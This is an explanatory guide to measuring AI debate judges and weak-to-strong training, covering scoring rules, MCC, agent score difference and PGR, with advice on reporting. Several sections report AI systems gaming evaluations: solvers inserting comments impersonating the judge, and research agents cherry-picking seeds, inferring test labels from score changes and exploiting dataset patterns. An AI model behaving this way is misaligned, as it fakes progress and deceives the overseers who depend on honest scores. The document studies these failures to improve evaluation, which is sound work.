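0.74 × log₂(0.95) + 0.26 × log₂(0.05) ≈ −1.18

If the same judge made the same decisions but said "74%" each time, the average would be −0.83.

The Brier score is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the judge gave the right answer, so lower is better and a constant 50% scores 0.25. The judge who is always 95% sure gets 0.24, and the one who says "74%" gets 0.19. The overconfident judge is slightly better than a constant 50% by the Brier score but clearly worse by the log score. The log score penalizes extreme mistakes much more heavily, and a judge who puts 0% on the right answer even once gets an average of minus infinity. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues use a Brier score for this reason, while Khan's team kept human judges' probabilities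 between 5% and 95%.

The logarithmic and Brier scoring rules are both proper, so judges get their best expected score by stating what they believe. A report should specify the base of the logarithm and the version of the Brier score. Some authors add up the squared errors for both answers, which doubles the Brier score.

Calibration error asks only whether stated confidence matches accuracy. The researcher sorts decisions into bins by confidence, such as 70–80% and 80–90%, and calculates

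calibration error = Σ (share of decisions in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

The judge who is right 74% of the time and 95% sure has an error of 0.21. A low error isn't necessarily good news, though. Someone who says "50%" to every question is perfectly calibrated and no help to anybody. When Michael and colleagues counted the judges' probabilities at every turn instead of only the last, GPT-4 debates had the lowest calibration error, apparently because judges in them so often stayed between 50% and 60%. (Khan and colleagues describe the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but it also depends on how well the judge separates right answers from wrong ones.)

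The calibration error also doesn't show whether judges were too confident or too cautious. Below 90% confidence, Michael's judges were too cautious after human debates and too confident after human consultancies. Above 90%, they were too confident in every condition. A chart of accuracy against confidence shows these differences. Small samples also inflate the calibration error. If 96 sessions, the number of human consultancies, were spread evenly over five bins, a perfectly calibrated judge would still show an error of about 0.07 by chance.

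When supervisors can pass doubtful cases to someone else, the useful measures are selective accuracy, which is the accuracy on decisions above a chosen confidence, and coverage, which is the share of decisions that remain. When Khan and colleagues discarded human verdicts on debates with less than 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the questions, and accuracy on those was 94%. Overall accuracy was 88%, which implies that the judges were right on about 77% of the discarded questions and were therefore underconfident on them.

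A confidence threshold of 75% may keep most verdicts in one condition and few in another, so papers should compare protocols at equal coverage, meaning the same share of verdicts kept. Khan and colleagues plotted accuracy at every level of coverage, and debate was more accurate than consultancy throughout, for both human judges and GPT-4-Turbo. With consultancy, GPT-4-Turbo was not especially accurate even on its most confident verdicts.

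### When the judge accepts or rejects a single answer

In the newer experiments, a model proposes one solution and the judge accepts or rejects it. If most solutions are right, a judge can get high accuracy by accepting all of them. Four counts describe the judge's decisions: right solutions accepted (true positives, TP), wrong solutions accepted (false positives, FP), wrong solutions rejected (true negatives, TN) and right solutions rejected (false negatives, FN).

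F1 measures how well the judge picks out one class of answers, counting both the ones it misses and the ones it wrongly includes. Macro-F1 is the plain average over the two classes:

F1 for right answers = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 for wrong answers = 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN)

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the verdicts and the truth, from −1 to 1:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

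Here are three invented judges of the same 100 answers, of which 80 are right.

| Judge | TP | FP | TN | FN | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 80% | 0.44 | 0 |
| Accepts 80 at random | 64 | 16 | 4 | 16 | 68% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Checks the answers | 68 | 6 | 14 | 12 | 82% | 0.75 | 0.50 |

By accuracy, the judge who checks is only two points better than the one who accepts everything. Macro-F1 and MCC separate them clearly. (For the judge who accepts everything, the MCC formula gives zero divided by zero, which researchers count as 0 by convention.)

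Macro-F1 has no fixed value for a judge who knows nothing. It is 0.44 for blind acceptance and 0.50 for random acceptance. MCC is 0 in either case, which makes it easier to interpret. But both measures depend on the mix of right and wrong answers, so a report has to give the mix as well. The judge who checks accepts 85% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. At those rates, MCC would be 0.56 if half the answers were right and 0.31 if 95% were.

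### The same verdicts under different measures

Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 because consultancy makes judges more inclined to agree with the proposer, and "raw accuracy can hide the direction of the mistakes". Their paper also breaks down the errors, so readers can check how much the choice of measure matters. The table shows how Opus 4.5 judged 119 logic puzzle solutions written by Opus 4.6, 72 of which were correct. The counts and the last three columns are calculated from the published percentages.

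| What the judge saw | Right solutions accepted (of 72) | Wrong solutions accepted (of 47) | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The solution only | 47 | 19 | 63% | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| The solution and the proposer's defence (open consultancy) | 69 | 33 | 70% | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| The same, with a critic (debate) | 71 | 22 | 81% | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Hearing the proposer's defence raised the judge's accuracy by seven points and increased MCC, but left macro-F1 unchanged. The judge accepted 33 wrong answers with the defence and 19 without it, so a developer who mainly wants to avoid rewarding wrong answers would consider the defence harmful.

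Debate is best on all three summary measures, but the judge still accepted slightly more wrong solutions after a debate than when it saw the solution alone. Elasky and colleagues say that debate helps mainly by stopping judges from endorsing wrong answers, but here that is true only in comparison with consultancy. When Opus 4.5 saw only the solution, it rejected a third of the correct ones, and the main effect of debate was to reduce those rejections. The paper reports this effect but gives its size only in the appendix.

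They argue that accepting a wrong answer is the worse error in training, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning pays, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. If that's so, no measure that treats the two errors alike can settle which protocol to train with. (A judge that rejected everything would never reward a wrong answer either, so the count of wrong acceptances can't settle it alone.)

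The measure also affects how large a gain looks. In the larger Qwen pairing on programming problems, the judge's error rate fell from 19.5% with consultancy to 12.1% with debate, a gain of about 7 points in accuracy. The paper reports the same verdicts as a 14-point gain in macro-F1. The gain is larger in macro-F1 because that measure gives half the weight to the wrong solutions, which were just over a quarter of the total, and F1 for that class rose by about 24 points. Neither figure is misleading by itself, but the 14-point gain is not comparable with the ten-point gain in accuracy in Khan's experiment.

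A breakdown by type of error can also expose a bad answer key. In an earlier experiment by the same team on BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks, judges accepted 90% of the supposedly wrong programs after a debate and 30% when they saw only the program. The team traced this to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions, whereas an accuracy figure alone would have suggested that debate had failed. One test required three files with the same name in one folder, which no file system allows. Both debaters wrote working programs, the judge accepted them, and the tests marked them wrong. An automated review later flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks.

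### Agent score difference

All these measures except win rate and Elo describe how well the judge does. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that what matters for training is how well the advocate does by telling the truth, since training pushes a model towards whatever scores best. Their agent score difference (ASD) takes two sessions on the same question:

1. The advocate argues for the true answer. Record the probability that the judge gives to it, p(true).
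2. The advocate argues for the false answer. Record the probability that the judge gives to that one, p(false).
3. ASD = log p(true) − log p(false).

In their example, the judge believes the truthful advocate with probability 0.8 and the lying one with probability 0.6. With natural logarithms, ASD = log 0.8 − log 0.6 ≈ 0.29. The two probabilities add up to more than 1 because they come from separate sessions. A positive ASD means the advocate does better when it is truthful, and 0 means it does equally well either way.

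A protocol called OpenTrust illustrates the difference between ASD and judge accuracy. In OpenTrust, the model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Judge accuracy is then as high as the model's own, but the judge would have believed the opposite answer just as readily. The judge assigns probability 1 to either answer when the model picks it, so ASD is log 1 − log 1 = 0, as it should be when there is no oversight.

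When two copies of one model debate simultaneously, swapping which copy is "the advocate" changes nothing, since the judge reads the same two arguments. So p(false) is 1 − p(true), and ASD is the logarithm of the judge's odds on the truth. A judge who puts 80% on the right answer gives an ASD of log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. For each question, ASD rises and falls with the judge's own score, so a study that only compares forms of simultaneous debate gains little by adding it.

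The experiment used a Brier version of the ASD, on a scale from −2 to 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, the judge alone 1.24, a single one-sided argument 1.23, and consultancy with questions between 0.28 and 0.37. The judge alone has an ASD because an advocate who can't influence the judge still scores better by backing the answer the judge already believes.

As printed, the Brier formula simplifies to 2 × (p(true) − p(false)), which is 0.4 in the example above instead of 0.29. The same score can be calculated from the judge's average probability for the truth. That probability is 0.8 in the honest session and 0.4 in the dishonest one, so the average is 0.6, and 2 × (2 × 0.6 − 1) is also 0.4. If researchers assign each side half the time, the formula therefore ranks protocols exactly as that average would, which brings ASD closer to older practice than the paper suggests. OpenTrust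 scores zero because ASD counts both sides equally, as assigned consultancy also does.

The main limit of ASD, which Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge, is that somebody has to produce the dishonest session. They instruct a model to argue for the false answer and assume that it does so about as well as a model that wanted to deceive. Michael's data suggest that the score depends heavily on how convincingly the consultant lies. If we replace the probabilities with the shares of honest and dishonest consultants whom judges believed, human consultancy scores log(0.88/0.40), or about 0.79, and GPT-4 consultancy scores log(0.74/0.13), or about 1.74. On this rough calculation, the same protocol rewards honesty more than twice as much with GPT-4, but only because the GPT-4 of 2023 lied unconvincingly. A report that uses ASD should give both probabilities, along with the concession rate.

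To estimate what happens with more capable advocates, the team plotted ASD against each advocate's expected score. There were only five advocates, and the four versions of consultancy gave slopes from −7.2 to +6.8, so these trends are too noisy to extrapolate. The team also suggests looking at the worst ASD a protocol produces as well as the average, since one successful deception may do serious damage.

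### Three curves for a training run

A single figure for a trained model describes it at only one point in training. In the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the solver's share of the judge's votes could rise because the solver got better at mathematics or at fooling the judge. The table illustrates both cases with invented numbers.

| Stage of training | Solver's accuracy | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Reward | Judge's MCC |
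|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 65% | 85% | 30% | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Middle | 75% | 85% | 30% | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| End | 68% | 98% | 85% | 0.94 | 0.25 |

From the reward, training seems to go well throughout, and best of all in the second half. Accuracy reveals that the solver got worse in that half, but an accuracy curve can also fall for reasons that have nothing to do with the judge, such as unstable training. MCC supplies the missing part, which is that the verdicts have come apart from the truth. (It also slips slightly in the first half, although the judge hasn't changed, because there are fewer wrong solutions. A drop of a few hundredths shouldn't alarm anyone.)

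Kenton and colleagues saw roughly this pattern when they trained a solver without a critic. They define reward hacking as a fall in the judge's MCC during training. They prefer MCC to accuracy partly because it reflects deception both by solvers who get wrong answers accepted and by critics who get right answers rejected.

The transcripts support that reading of the curves. By 30% of the way through training, the solver was inserting comments impersonating the judge or the critic in about 90% of its solutions. The judge's visible responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic in training, MCC held steady for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak.

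The three curves don't always move together, so readers can't infer one from the other two. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update*, reported that the solver's accuracy rose while judge hacking got worse. Kenton and colleagues found a milder divergence when they prompted both players to mislead a weakened judge. Peak accuracy was about the same as with ordinary prompts, but the judge's verdicts were less reliable. Reporting only accuracy would have missed the problem in both cases. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues more generally that methods that train a model on its own judgments wrongly assume that its verdicts track correctness. Where there is an answer key, judge MCC directly measures how well verdicts track correctness.

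Reporting only the MCC at the end of the run isn't enough either. With the weakened judge and a rebuttal from the solver, MCC started lower than with the standard judge but declined at a similar rate. The solver ended up almost as accurate, so Kenton and colleagues suggest that the speed of the decline may matter more than the level.

In debate, a flat reward curve doesn't show whether the models are learning. The critic loses whatever the solver gains, so the curve stays flat both when they improve at the same pace and when neither improves. To distinguish these cases, Kenton and colleagues paired solvers from one stage of training with critics from slightly earlier and later stages. The solver kept improving for about the first 40% of the run and the critic for about the first 25%.

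The report should include whether the curves come from training or held-out problems, and how they were smoothed. Kenton and colleagues show curves for both sets of problems. They found that a solver's reward from an AI judge carried over to new problems better than its reward from the answer key, perhaps because a trick that fools the judge works on any problem. To smooth the curves, they added up the four counts over neighbouring steps and calculated MCC from the totals. Averaging the MCC values for each step would give a small batch as much weight as a large one.

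Inference-only experiments can also produce a curve. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) let debaters pick the best of N drafts and increased the pressure on the judge by raising N, with each value of N giving one point on the curve. The debaters sometimes overfitted to the judge, and where they did, extra rounds of debate reduced the overfitting.

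### The raw counts

A paper can't print every measure that a later reader might want, but it can publish the numbers behind them.

| What the team publishes | What a reader can calculate |
|---|---|
| Right and wrong answers accepted and rejected, for each condition | Accuracy, both error rates, macro-F1, MCC |
| Honest and dishonest consultants believed and disbelieved | Accuracy by side, consultants' win rates |
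| Wins for every pair of debaters, with each assignment of sides | Win rates, Elo ratings |
| The judge's probability for the right answer in every session | Log and Brier scores, calibration error, selective accuracy |
| Both probabilities for each question, from the honest and the dishonest session | ASD |
| The four counts and the average reward at each step of training | All three training curves |

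The counts need labels in words, because the same error can be called a false positive or a false negative. Elasky and colleagues treat agreement as positive, so they call it a false positive when a critic agrees with a wrong solution. Anyone who thinks of the critic as a fault detector would call it a false negative.

The first row also needs a fifth count, for verdicts in an invalid format. When Elasky and colleagues gave the gpt-oss-20B judge a simpler prompt, the share of debate verdicts in a valid format fell from over 99% to 87%, and they suspect this caused part of the drop in its macro-F1. If 13% of a judge's verdicts are invalid and it is right on 80% of the rest, its accuracy is 80% when the researchers exclude the invalid verdicts and about 70% when they count them as wrong.

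## Scoring weak-to-strong training

Most weak-to-strong papers have one headline metric, performance gap recovered (PGR). PGR is the strong student's gain over its weak supervisor, divided by the gain it could have made with correct labels. A student that matches the strong ceiling scores 1.

Dividing by the available gain makes tasks easier to compare, since a five-point gain is large if six points were available but small if 40 were. But it hides how many points were gained. In a side experiment, Burns and colleagues trained two modern image models on labels from AlexNet, a much older and weaker model.

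| Strong model | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | Gain in points | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 4.1 | 58% |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 7.6 | 42% |

The second student is more accurate and gained nearly twice as much, but its PGR is lower because it had a larger gap to close. Very different gains can also give nearly the same PGR. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained one 14-billion-parameter model on science questions with two different supervisors. The student gained 13.2 points with the weaker supervisor and 4.3 points with the better one, but the PGRs were 46% and 45%.

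PGR is the same whether a team calculates it from accuracy or from the error rate, because one is 100% minus the other. Other changes of measure do alter it. If a supervisor, student and ceiling are typically off by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 on a numerical task, PGR is 0.50. With squared errors (0.16, 0.09 and 0.04), it is 0.58. A report therefore needs to give the measure and all three scores so that readers can calculate PGR themselves.

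### The 2023 results by task

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much compute to pretrain as the smallest. They trained the supervisor on half of each dataset and had it label the other half.

The experiments used three kinds of task. The first was a collection of 22 language datasets converted into yes/no questions, such as whether a proposed answer is correct. The second was chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best move. The third was the data used to train ChatGPT's reward model, where the model had to predict which of two replies a person preferred.

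| Task | PGR with plain training on weak labels | The most successful change | PGR after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language datasets (median) | Over 20% with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | A bonus for confident disagreement | From about 25% to nearly 80% with the weakest supervisor and strongest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps | A chain of models, each supervising a somewhat larger one | Higher, especially for the largest students |
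| ChatGPT preferences | About 10%, almost never over 20% | First training the model on the replies themselves, without the ratings | Roughly 10 to 20 points higher |

The figure of nearly 80% describes one pairing on one kind of task. The last row is the closest to how developers actually train assistants, and there plain training recovered very little. (All of this describes models from 2023.)

The confidence bonus works by changing what the student learns to match. In ordinary training, the student's loss measures how far its prediction f(x) is from the weak label f_w(x). Burns and colleagues added a second term:

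loss = (1 − α) × CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α × CE(f(x), f̂(x))

CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of the mismatch between two predictions, and f̂(x) is the student's prediction rounded to yes or no. The weight α rises during the first fifth of training, reaching 0.75 for the largest students. Training therefore partly rewards a student for keeping its own answer when that answer differs from its supervisor's.

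Burns and colleagues explain in their appendix that the rounding threshold moves so that exactly half of each batch counts as "yes", which relies on knowing that half the answers in these datasets are correct. They say this made little difference in most cases but a significant one in a few. Someone with unbalanced data who didn't know the balance couldn't apply the method in the same way. This kind of loss also doesn't always help. When Lang and colleagues used it on BoolQ with GPT-2 as the supervisor, the student did worse than GPT-2, with a PGR of −11%.

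Chess shows why a fourth score is useful. The GPT-4 models' pretraining data included many games by good players, so the models could solve some puzzles with no further training. Students with very weak supervisors sometimes did worse than the same model before training on weak labels. PGR can't reveal this because its formula doesn't include the strong model's score from before that training.

### How far the weak model resembles a human supervisor

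Burns and colleagues see imitation of the supervisor's errors and pretraining leakage as the two weaknesses in the analogy with human supervisors. They ran a small test of each, and the result for imitation is rather discouraging.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" made the supervisor trivial to imitate by adding its verdict to every question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training, and from around 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence bonus. The students in the main experiment may have done well partly because they were poor at predicting a smaller model's mistakes. Larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller ones did.

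PGR also depends on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. Burns and colleagues created several sets of labels with the same error rate, putting the errors on random questions in one set, on the longest questions in another, and on the questions the ceiling model was most confident about in a third. PGR varied enormously across the sets. Random errors are easy to overcome because they have no pattern for the student to learn, but human errors aren't random. A report that gives only the supervisor's accuracy therefore doesn't show what kind of errors the labels contain. One simple addition is the share of the supervisor's mistakes that the student repeats.

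Pretraining leakage is a concern because GPT-4's training data very probably included science questions much like those in the test. The image experiment above was meant to avoid this by using models pretrained on images without category labels. The students still recovered 42% and 58% of the gap, which suggests that leakage isn't the whole explanation, but doesn't show how much it contributed to the language results. Reports can help by giving the strong model's score before any training on the task and stating whether the test data were public before pretraining ended.

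### Weak ceilings and small gaps

Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, so that PGR is 0.50. If the team stops training the ceiling model too early and it reaches only 75%, PGR rises to 10/15, or 0.67, even though the student hasn't improved.

It is easy to undertune the ceiling model, because researchers spend their time tuning their own method and may run the ceiling once with default settings. Burns and colleagues avoided this in the preference task. When they gave the student extra training on the replies, they gave the ceiling model the same extra training, and the ceiling rose as well. Had they kept the old ceiling, the improvement in PGR would have looked larger.

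PGR is also a noisy figure when the gap is small. If each of the three scores has an independent standard error of σ, the standard error of PGR is approximately

(σ / gap) × √(1 + PGR² + (1 − PGR)²)

The 1 under the root comes from the student's score, PGR² from the ceiling and (1 − PGR)² from the floor. At a PGR of 0.50 the root is about 1.22. With a standard error of one point on each score, PGR has an error of 0.06 if the gap is 20 points and 0.24 if it is 5 points. In the second case, a 95% interval runs from about 0 to about 1, so the experiment has told us almost nothing about how much of the gap the student recovered. (Testing all the models on the same questions usually reduces the error somewhat.)

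Gaps this small occur in published work. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had a small chat model solve mathematics problems, kept the answers it gave most consistently, and trained a much larger model on them. They then had the larger model answer the discarded problems and used its most consistent answers for a second round of training. The paper reports PGRs of 121% for Llama 3 on both GSM8K (grade-school problems) and the harder MATH set, and 127% for a DeepSeek model on MATH.

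A PGR over 100% means that the student beat the ceiling. For the DeepSeek model, which had a PGR of 127%, the published accuracies and PGRs imply a floor of 11.4%, a ceiling of 19.6% and a student at 21.8%. The test had 500 problems, so the gap between floor and ceiling was 41 problems, and each one moved PGR by 2.4 points. The student solved 11 more problems than the ceiling model, which might be luck. But students beat the ceiling in three of the four combinations of model and dataset, so the ceilings were probably too low, and a PGR of 127% does not mean that weak supervision has been solved. One possible reason for the low ceilings is that the ceiling model learned from the datasets' own solutions, while the students learned from solutions written by models, which may be easier for another model to learn from.

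The small gap on GSM8K also makes PGR sensitive to minor choices. Shi and colleagues tried several thresholds for how consistent an answer had to be. Across four of them, final accuracy varied by less than a percentage point, from 80.7% to 81.5%, but PGR varied from about 107% to 121%, and the headline figure is the highest of these.

Working backwards like this can also expose misprints. For Llama 3 on MATH, Shi and colleagues give an accuracy of 18.2% for plain weak-to-strong training, with a PGR of 36%. Their later results on the same task (34.4% and 35.2%, with PGRs of 113% and 121%) imply a floor of 23.8% and a ceiling of 33.2%, so a PGR of 36% should correspond to an accuracy of 27.2%. A reader who accepted the 18.2% figure would think the new method added 17 points, but it probably added eight.

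### The same data with a different floor

PGR no longer always starts from the weak supervisor. In their 2026 study, Kenton and colleagues report that adding a critic to training recovered 45% of the gap. Their floor was a solver trained on the judge's feedback without a critic (72.63%), their ceiling was a solver trained on verified answers (77.30%), and the solver trained with a critic reached 74.74%:

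(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 45%

Since the judge is the supervisor here, its own score on the same problems (66.70%) is the closest equivalent to the original floor.

| Floor | PGR without a critic | PGR with a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Solver trained without a critic (72.63%) | 0% | 45% |
| The judge's own score (66.70%) | 56% | 76% |

Kenton and colleagues chose the more demanding floor, which suits their question of whether a critic improves on ordinary AI feedback. Their 45% therefore isn't directly comparable with the 80% from 2023. Under the older definition their figure is 76%, and more than half of the gap closes without a critic.

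Their ceiling comes from a single training run, whereas the floor pools three runs and the debate result pools four. If the true ceiling were 75.85%, the lower end of their 95% interval, the critic would have recovered 66% of the gap instead of 45%. The ceiling also depends on the amount of data, since the solver trained on verified answers did worse on the validation set when the team trained on a fifth of the problems.

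*Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025), a mathematical analysis of weak-to-strong training, uses yet another ceiling, a model trained on the correct labels for both halves of the data, including the half that the supervisor trained on. The extra data should raise the ceiling and so lower PGR. The paper also calculates PGR from squared error instead of accuracy.

| Study | Floor | Ceiling |
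|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues; Lang and colleagues | Small model trained on correct labels | Strong model trained on correct labels |
| Shi and colleagues | Small chat model as released | Strong model trained on correct answers |
| Dong and colleagues | Small model trained on the labelled half | Strong model trained on correct labels for both halves |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | Strong model trained on a judge's feedback | Strong model trained on verified answers |

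All of these choices are reasonable, and requiring one of them would probably be a mistake. But a PGR figure is hard to interpret unless the paper describes both the weak baseline and the strong ceiling.

### When it would be better to train on the labels directly

The supervisor in these experiments learns from correct labels. Why not give those labels straight to the strong model? Dong and colleagues measure this with the outperforming ratio (OPR):

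OPR = error of the strong model trained directly on the labelled half / error of the weak-to-strong student

When OPR is below 1, direct training gives a better model and takes less compute. Suppose the supervisor's error is 0.20, the student's is 0.12 and the ceiling's is 0.04. PGR is then a respectable 0.50. But if the strong model reaches an error of 0.09 when trained directly on the labels used to train the supervisor, OPR is 0.75 and the weak supervisor was unnecessary.

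Dong and colleagues found cases like this in simulations. When the two models relied on much the same features of the data, the student beat its supervisor but not the directly trained model. When they relied on different features, the student could beat both, as long as labels were fairly scarce. In their example, the models identify the make of a car. If the supervisor uses the body shape and the student uses the badge, the supervisor's mistakes act as random noise in the student's training and average out over many examples. If both use the body shape, the student inherits the mistakes. This fits Burns and colleagues' finding that random errors do little harm.

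How much OPR matters depends on the paper's claim. In the analogy with superhuman models, the supervisor stands for people who can't label the hard cases correctly, so direct training isn't an option. But a paper that offers weak-to-strong training as a practical way to save on labelling needs to report OPR, because its readers will have the labels.

The same reasoning applies to correct labels from other datasets. In the method proposed by Lang and colleagues, the strong model first learns to predict whether it can answer a question correctly, and it uses the weak label only when it probably can't. Learning this requires correct answers from a different dataset. The method beat plain training on all three test datasets, but it also used more information, so the comparison is hard to judge unless the report lists every set of correct labels that any model used.

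### Stopping training with the answer key

A strong student often improves and then gets worse as it begins to learn the supervisor's mistakes, so its score depends on when training stops. Burns and colleagues measured how much a team could gain by using the correct test labels to choose the best version of the model from training, which they call cheating.

| Task | Stopping rule in the main results | Gain in PGR from choosing the best version with the answer key |
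|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Best agreement with weak labels on held-out questions | About 10 points (15 compared with the end of training) |
| ChatGPT preferences | One pass through the data | About 5 points |

Ten or fifteen points is as large as many of the improvements reported for new methods in this field. If one team uses the answer key to choose its checkpoint (a saved version of the model) and another doesn't, that alone could explain the first team's higher PGR. The benefit also differs between methods. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, using the key added about 15 points with plain training but only about 5 with the confidence bonus, so comparing best checkpoints would make the bonus look less useful than it is.

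Kenton and colleagues used the same validation answers to choose each run's peak and to estimate the accuracy there, which tends to make the estimate slightly too high. They did the same for the floor and the ceiling, so this could raise or lower PGR. Using one set of problems to find the peak and another to measure its accuracy would avoid this bias.

### What happened when agents optimised PGR

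In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), a study in which AI agents tried to raise PGR by themselves. The study used a supervisor with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion, and their task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Then nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings and code. They reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

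The agents never saw the test labels, but they could submit predictions to a server as often as they liked and receive a PGR each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect turned the test set into a validation set, which is used to choose between methods rather than to measure the chosen one.

The agents also gamed the score in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. Some tried many random seeds (the numbers that set the chance elements of training), kept the luckiest result and built on it. Some worked out individual test labels from small changes in the score. On the mathematics and coding tasks, they found patterns in the data that revealed the answers without a supervisor. The team fixed some of these loopholes, and the agents found others. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, the researchers detected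 and disqualified the entries that cheated.

Limiting the number of submissions suppressed the gaming only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours. At looser limits, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully.

The best evidence of how much of the 0.97 is real comes from tasks the agents hadn't optimised for. The researchers applied two of the agents' methods to mathematics and coding, readjusting the settings but not changing the methods themselves.

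| Method | Chat preferences | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second method | Not stated in the summary | 0.75 | Below 0 |

The agents' method scored 0.47 on coding, and the best human-tuned method scored about half that. A method that only exploited the chat test set would not have done this well elsewhere, so the agents evidently found something useful. But a high score on one dataset may not carry over to another. The second method, for example, relied on the strong model's ability to answer without any training, which was much worse for coding.

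The team also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and the gain of half a point was within the noise. They suspect that they extracted the model's preferences too crudely, and they tested only one idea. The two accounts differ on which idea it was. Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective method, while Wen and colleagues call it one of the best, with a PGR of 0.78 on the original task. If Wen and colleagues are right, nobody has yet tried the 0.97 method at production scale. The half-point gain is also hard to compare with a PGR without the floor and ceiling.

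### Attempts, seeds and access to the test set

Trying many versions and reporting the best raises a score even when nobody cheats. Suppose a student's true accuracy is 70%, the supervisor's is 60%, the ceiling is 80%, and chance moves each measured score by about one point. The best of 100 equally good attempts will measure about 72.5% on average, which raises PGR from 0.50 to 0.63. If the supervisor is at 67.5% and the ceiling at 72.5%, the same luck raises PGR from 0.50 to 1.00, and the weak supervisor appears to have trained the student as well as correct labels would.

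Human researchers do this too, more slowly. Burns and colleagues mention in a footnote that they checked results against the correct labels many times while developing their methods. As a safeguard, they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets until the end. This was a good precaution and should have been described in the main text.

A later Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), handled the record of attempts better. Its agents looked for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. This isn't weak-to-strong training, but the score is similar to PGR, with the untrained model as the floor and a perfect score as the ceiling. Under-training can't lower this ceiling, but a perfect score may be out of reach, which would make a method look worse than it is. The table compares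 what the three studies disclose.

| | Burns and colleagues | Wen and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to scores during development | Researchers checked "many times" | Agents had unlimited submissions | Agents saw scores for some benchmarks but not for a held-out one |
| Amount of searching | No count | 800 agent-hours | 44 to 221 methods for each behaviour, all plotted |
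| Kept back for a final test | GPT-4 and about half the language datasets | Mathematics and coding | A held-out benchmark, then a separate behavioural audit |

Chen and colleagues used the held-out benchmark to choose among the leading methods before the audit, so they call it a validation set for that purpose and treat only the audit as a test. Each agent had to write a short description of its method before seeing any results, and the system then locked the text so that nobody could invent a rationale afterwards.

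Whether people or agents did the research, a weak-to-strong report should say who could see test scores, how many times they looked, and whether they saw one overall figure or results for single questions. It should count the methods, settings and seeds that the team tried, including the failures, and say whether the headline result is an average or the best. It should also say how much effort went into the baseline. Two people working for a week and nine agents working for 800 hours do very different amounts of searching, which may explain some of the gap between 0.23 and 0.97.

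The final test should use a dataset that wasn't used in development. A new split of a development dataset isn't enough. Wen and colleagues included harder or differently sourced questions in their test sets to catch overfitting, but in mathematics and coding, methods that exploited patterns in the data still passed.

Experiments need a rule for random seeds that is fixed in advance, such as running every method with five seeds and reporting the average and spread. Chen and colleagues excluded 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs for cheating, and one common offence was resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score.

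## Assigning sessions, sample size and statistical analysis

Suppose judges improve during a study, so that they are right in 76% of sessions before June and 84% from June onwards, whatever the format. If half the debates but none of the consultancies took place before June, judges would be right in 80% of debates and 84% of consultancies, and the difference would be due entirely to when the sessions were held.

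With random assignment, chance decides which sessions are debates and which are consultancies, so neither format systematically gets better judges or easier questions. Concurrent assignment means running both formats over the same period. A study needs both precautions, because experimenters can randomly assign a session only to a format that is available at the time.

Michael and colleagues ran into this problem because they began collecting debates in February 2023 but developed consultancy only in June. The participants changed between spring and summer, and some worked much faster than others. The bias could favor either method, since the summer judges may have been better or worse than the spring ones.

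Their appendix contains two checks. The first tests whether some stories were much easier than others. If they were, verdicts on the same story would be similar, and the variance within stories would be clearly smaller than the variance overall. For debates it was 0.15 within stories and 0.13 overall, so there was no sign of this, though with fewer than three debates per story on average, the check could easily miss a moderate effect. The second check fits a model in which each judge has a general skill level plus an adjustment for each format. In that model, a typical judge is right about 86% of the time in debates and 75% in consultancies.

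The checks account for shared stories and differences between judges, but not for practice, changes in who was debating, or anything else that shifted between February and June. Comparing only the sessions from June onwards would directly address the difference in timing, but would leave a smaller sample.

A new study with human judges can avoid most of this by giving every judge both formats each week, in random order, and by using each question in both formats with different judges. This is easier with model judges, because the same model can judge a question in every format with no memory of earlier sessions.

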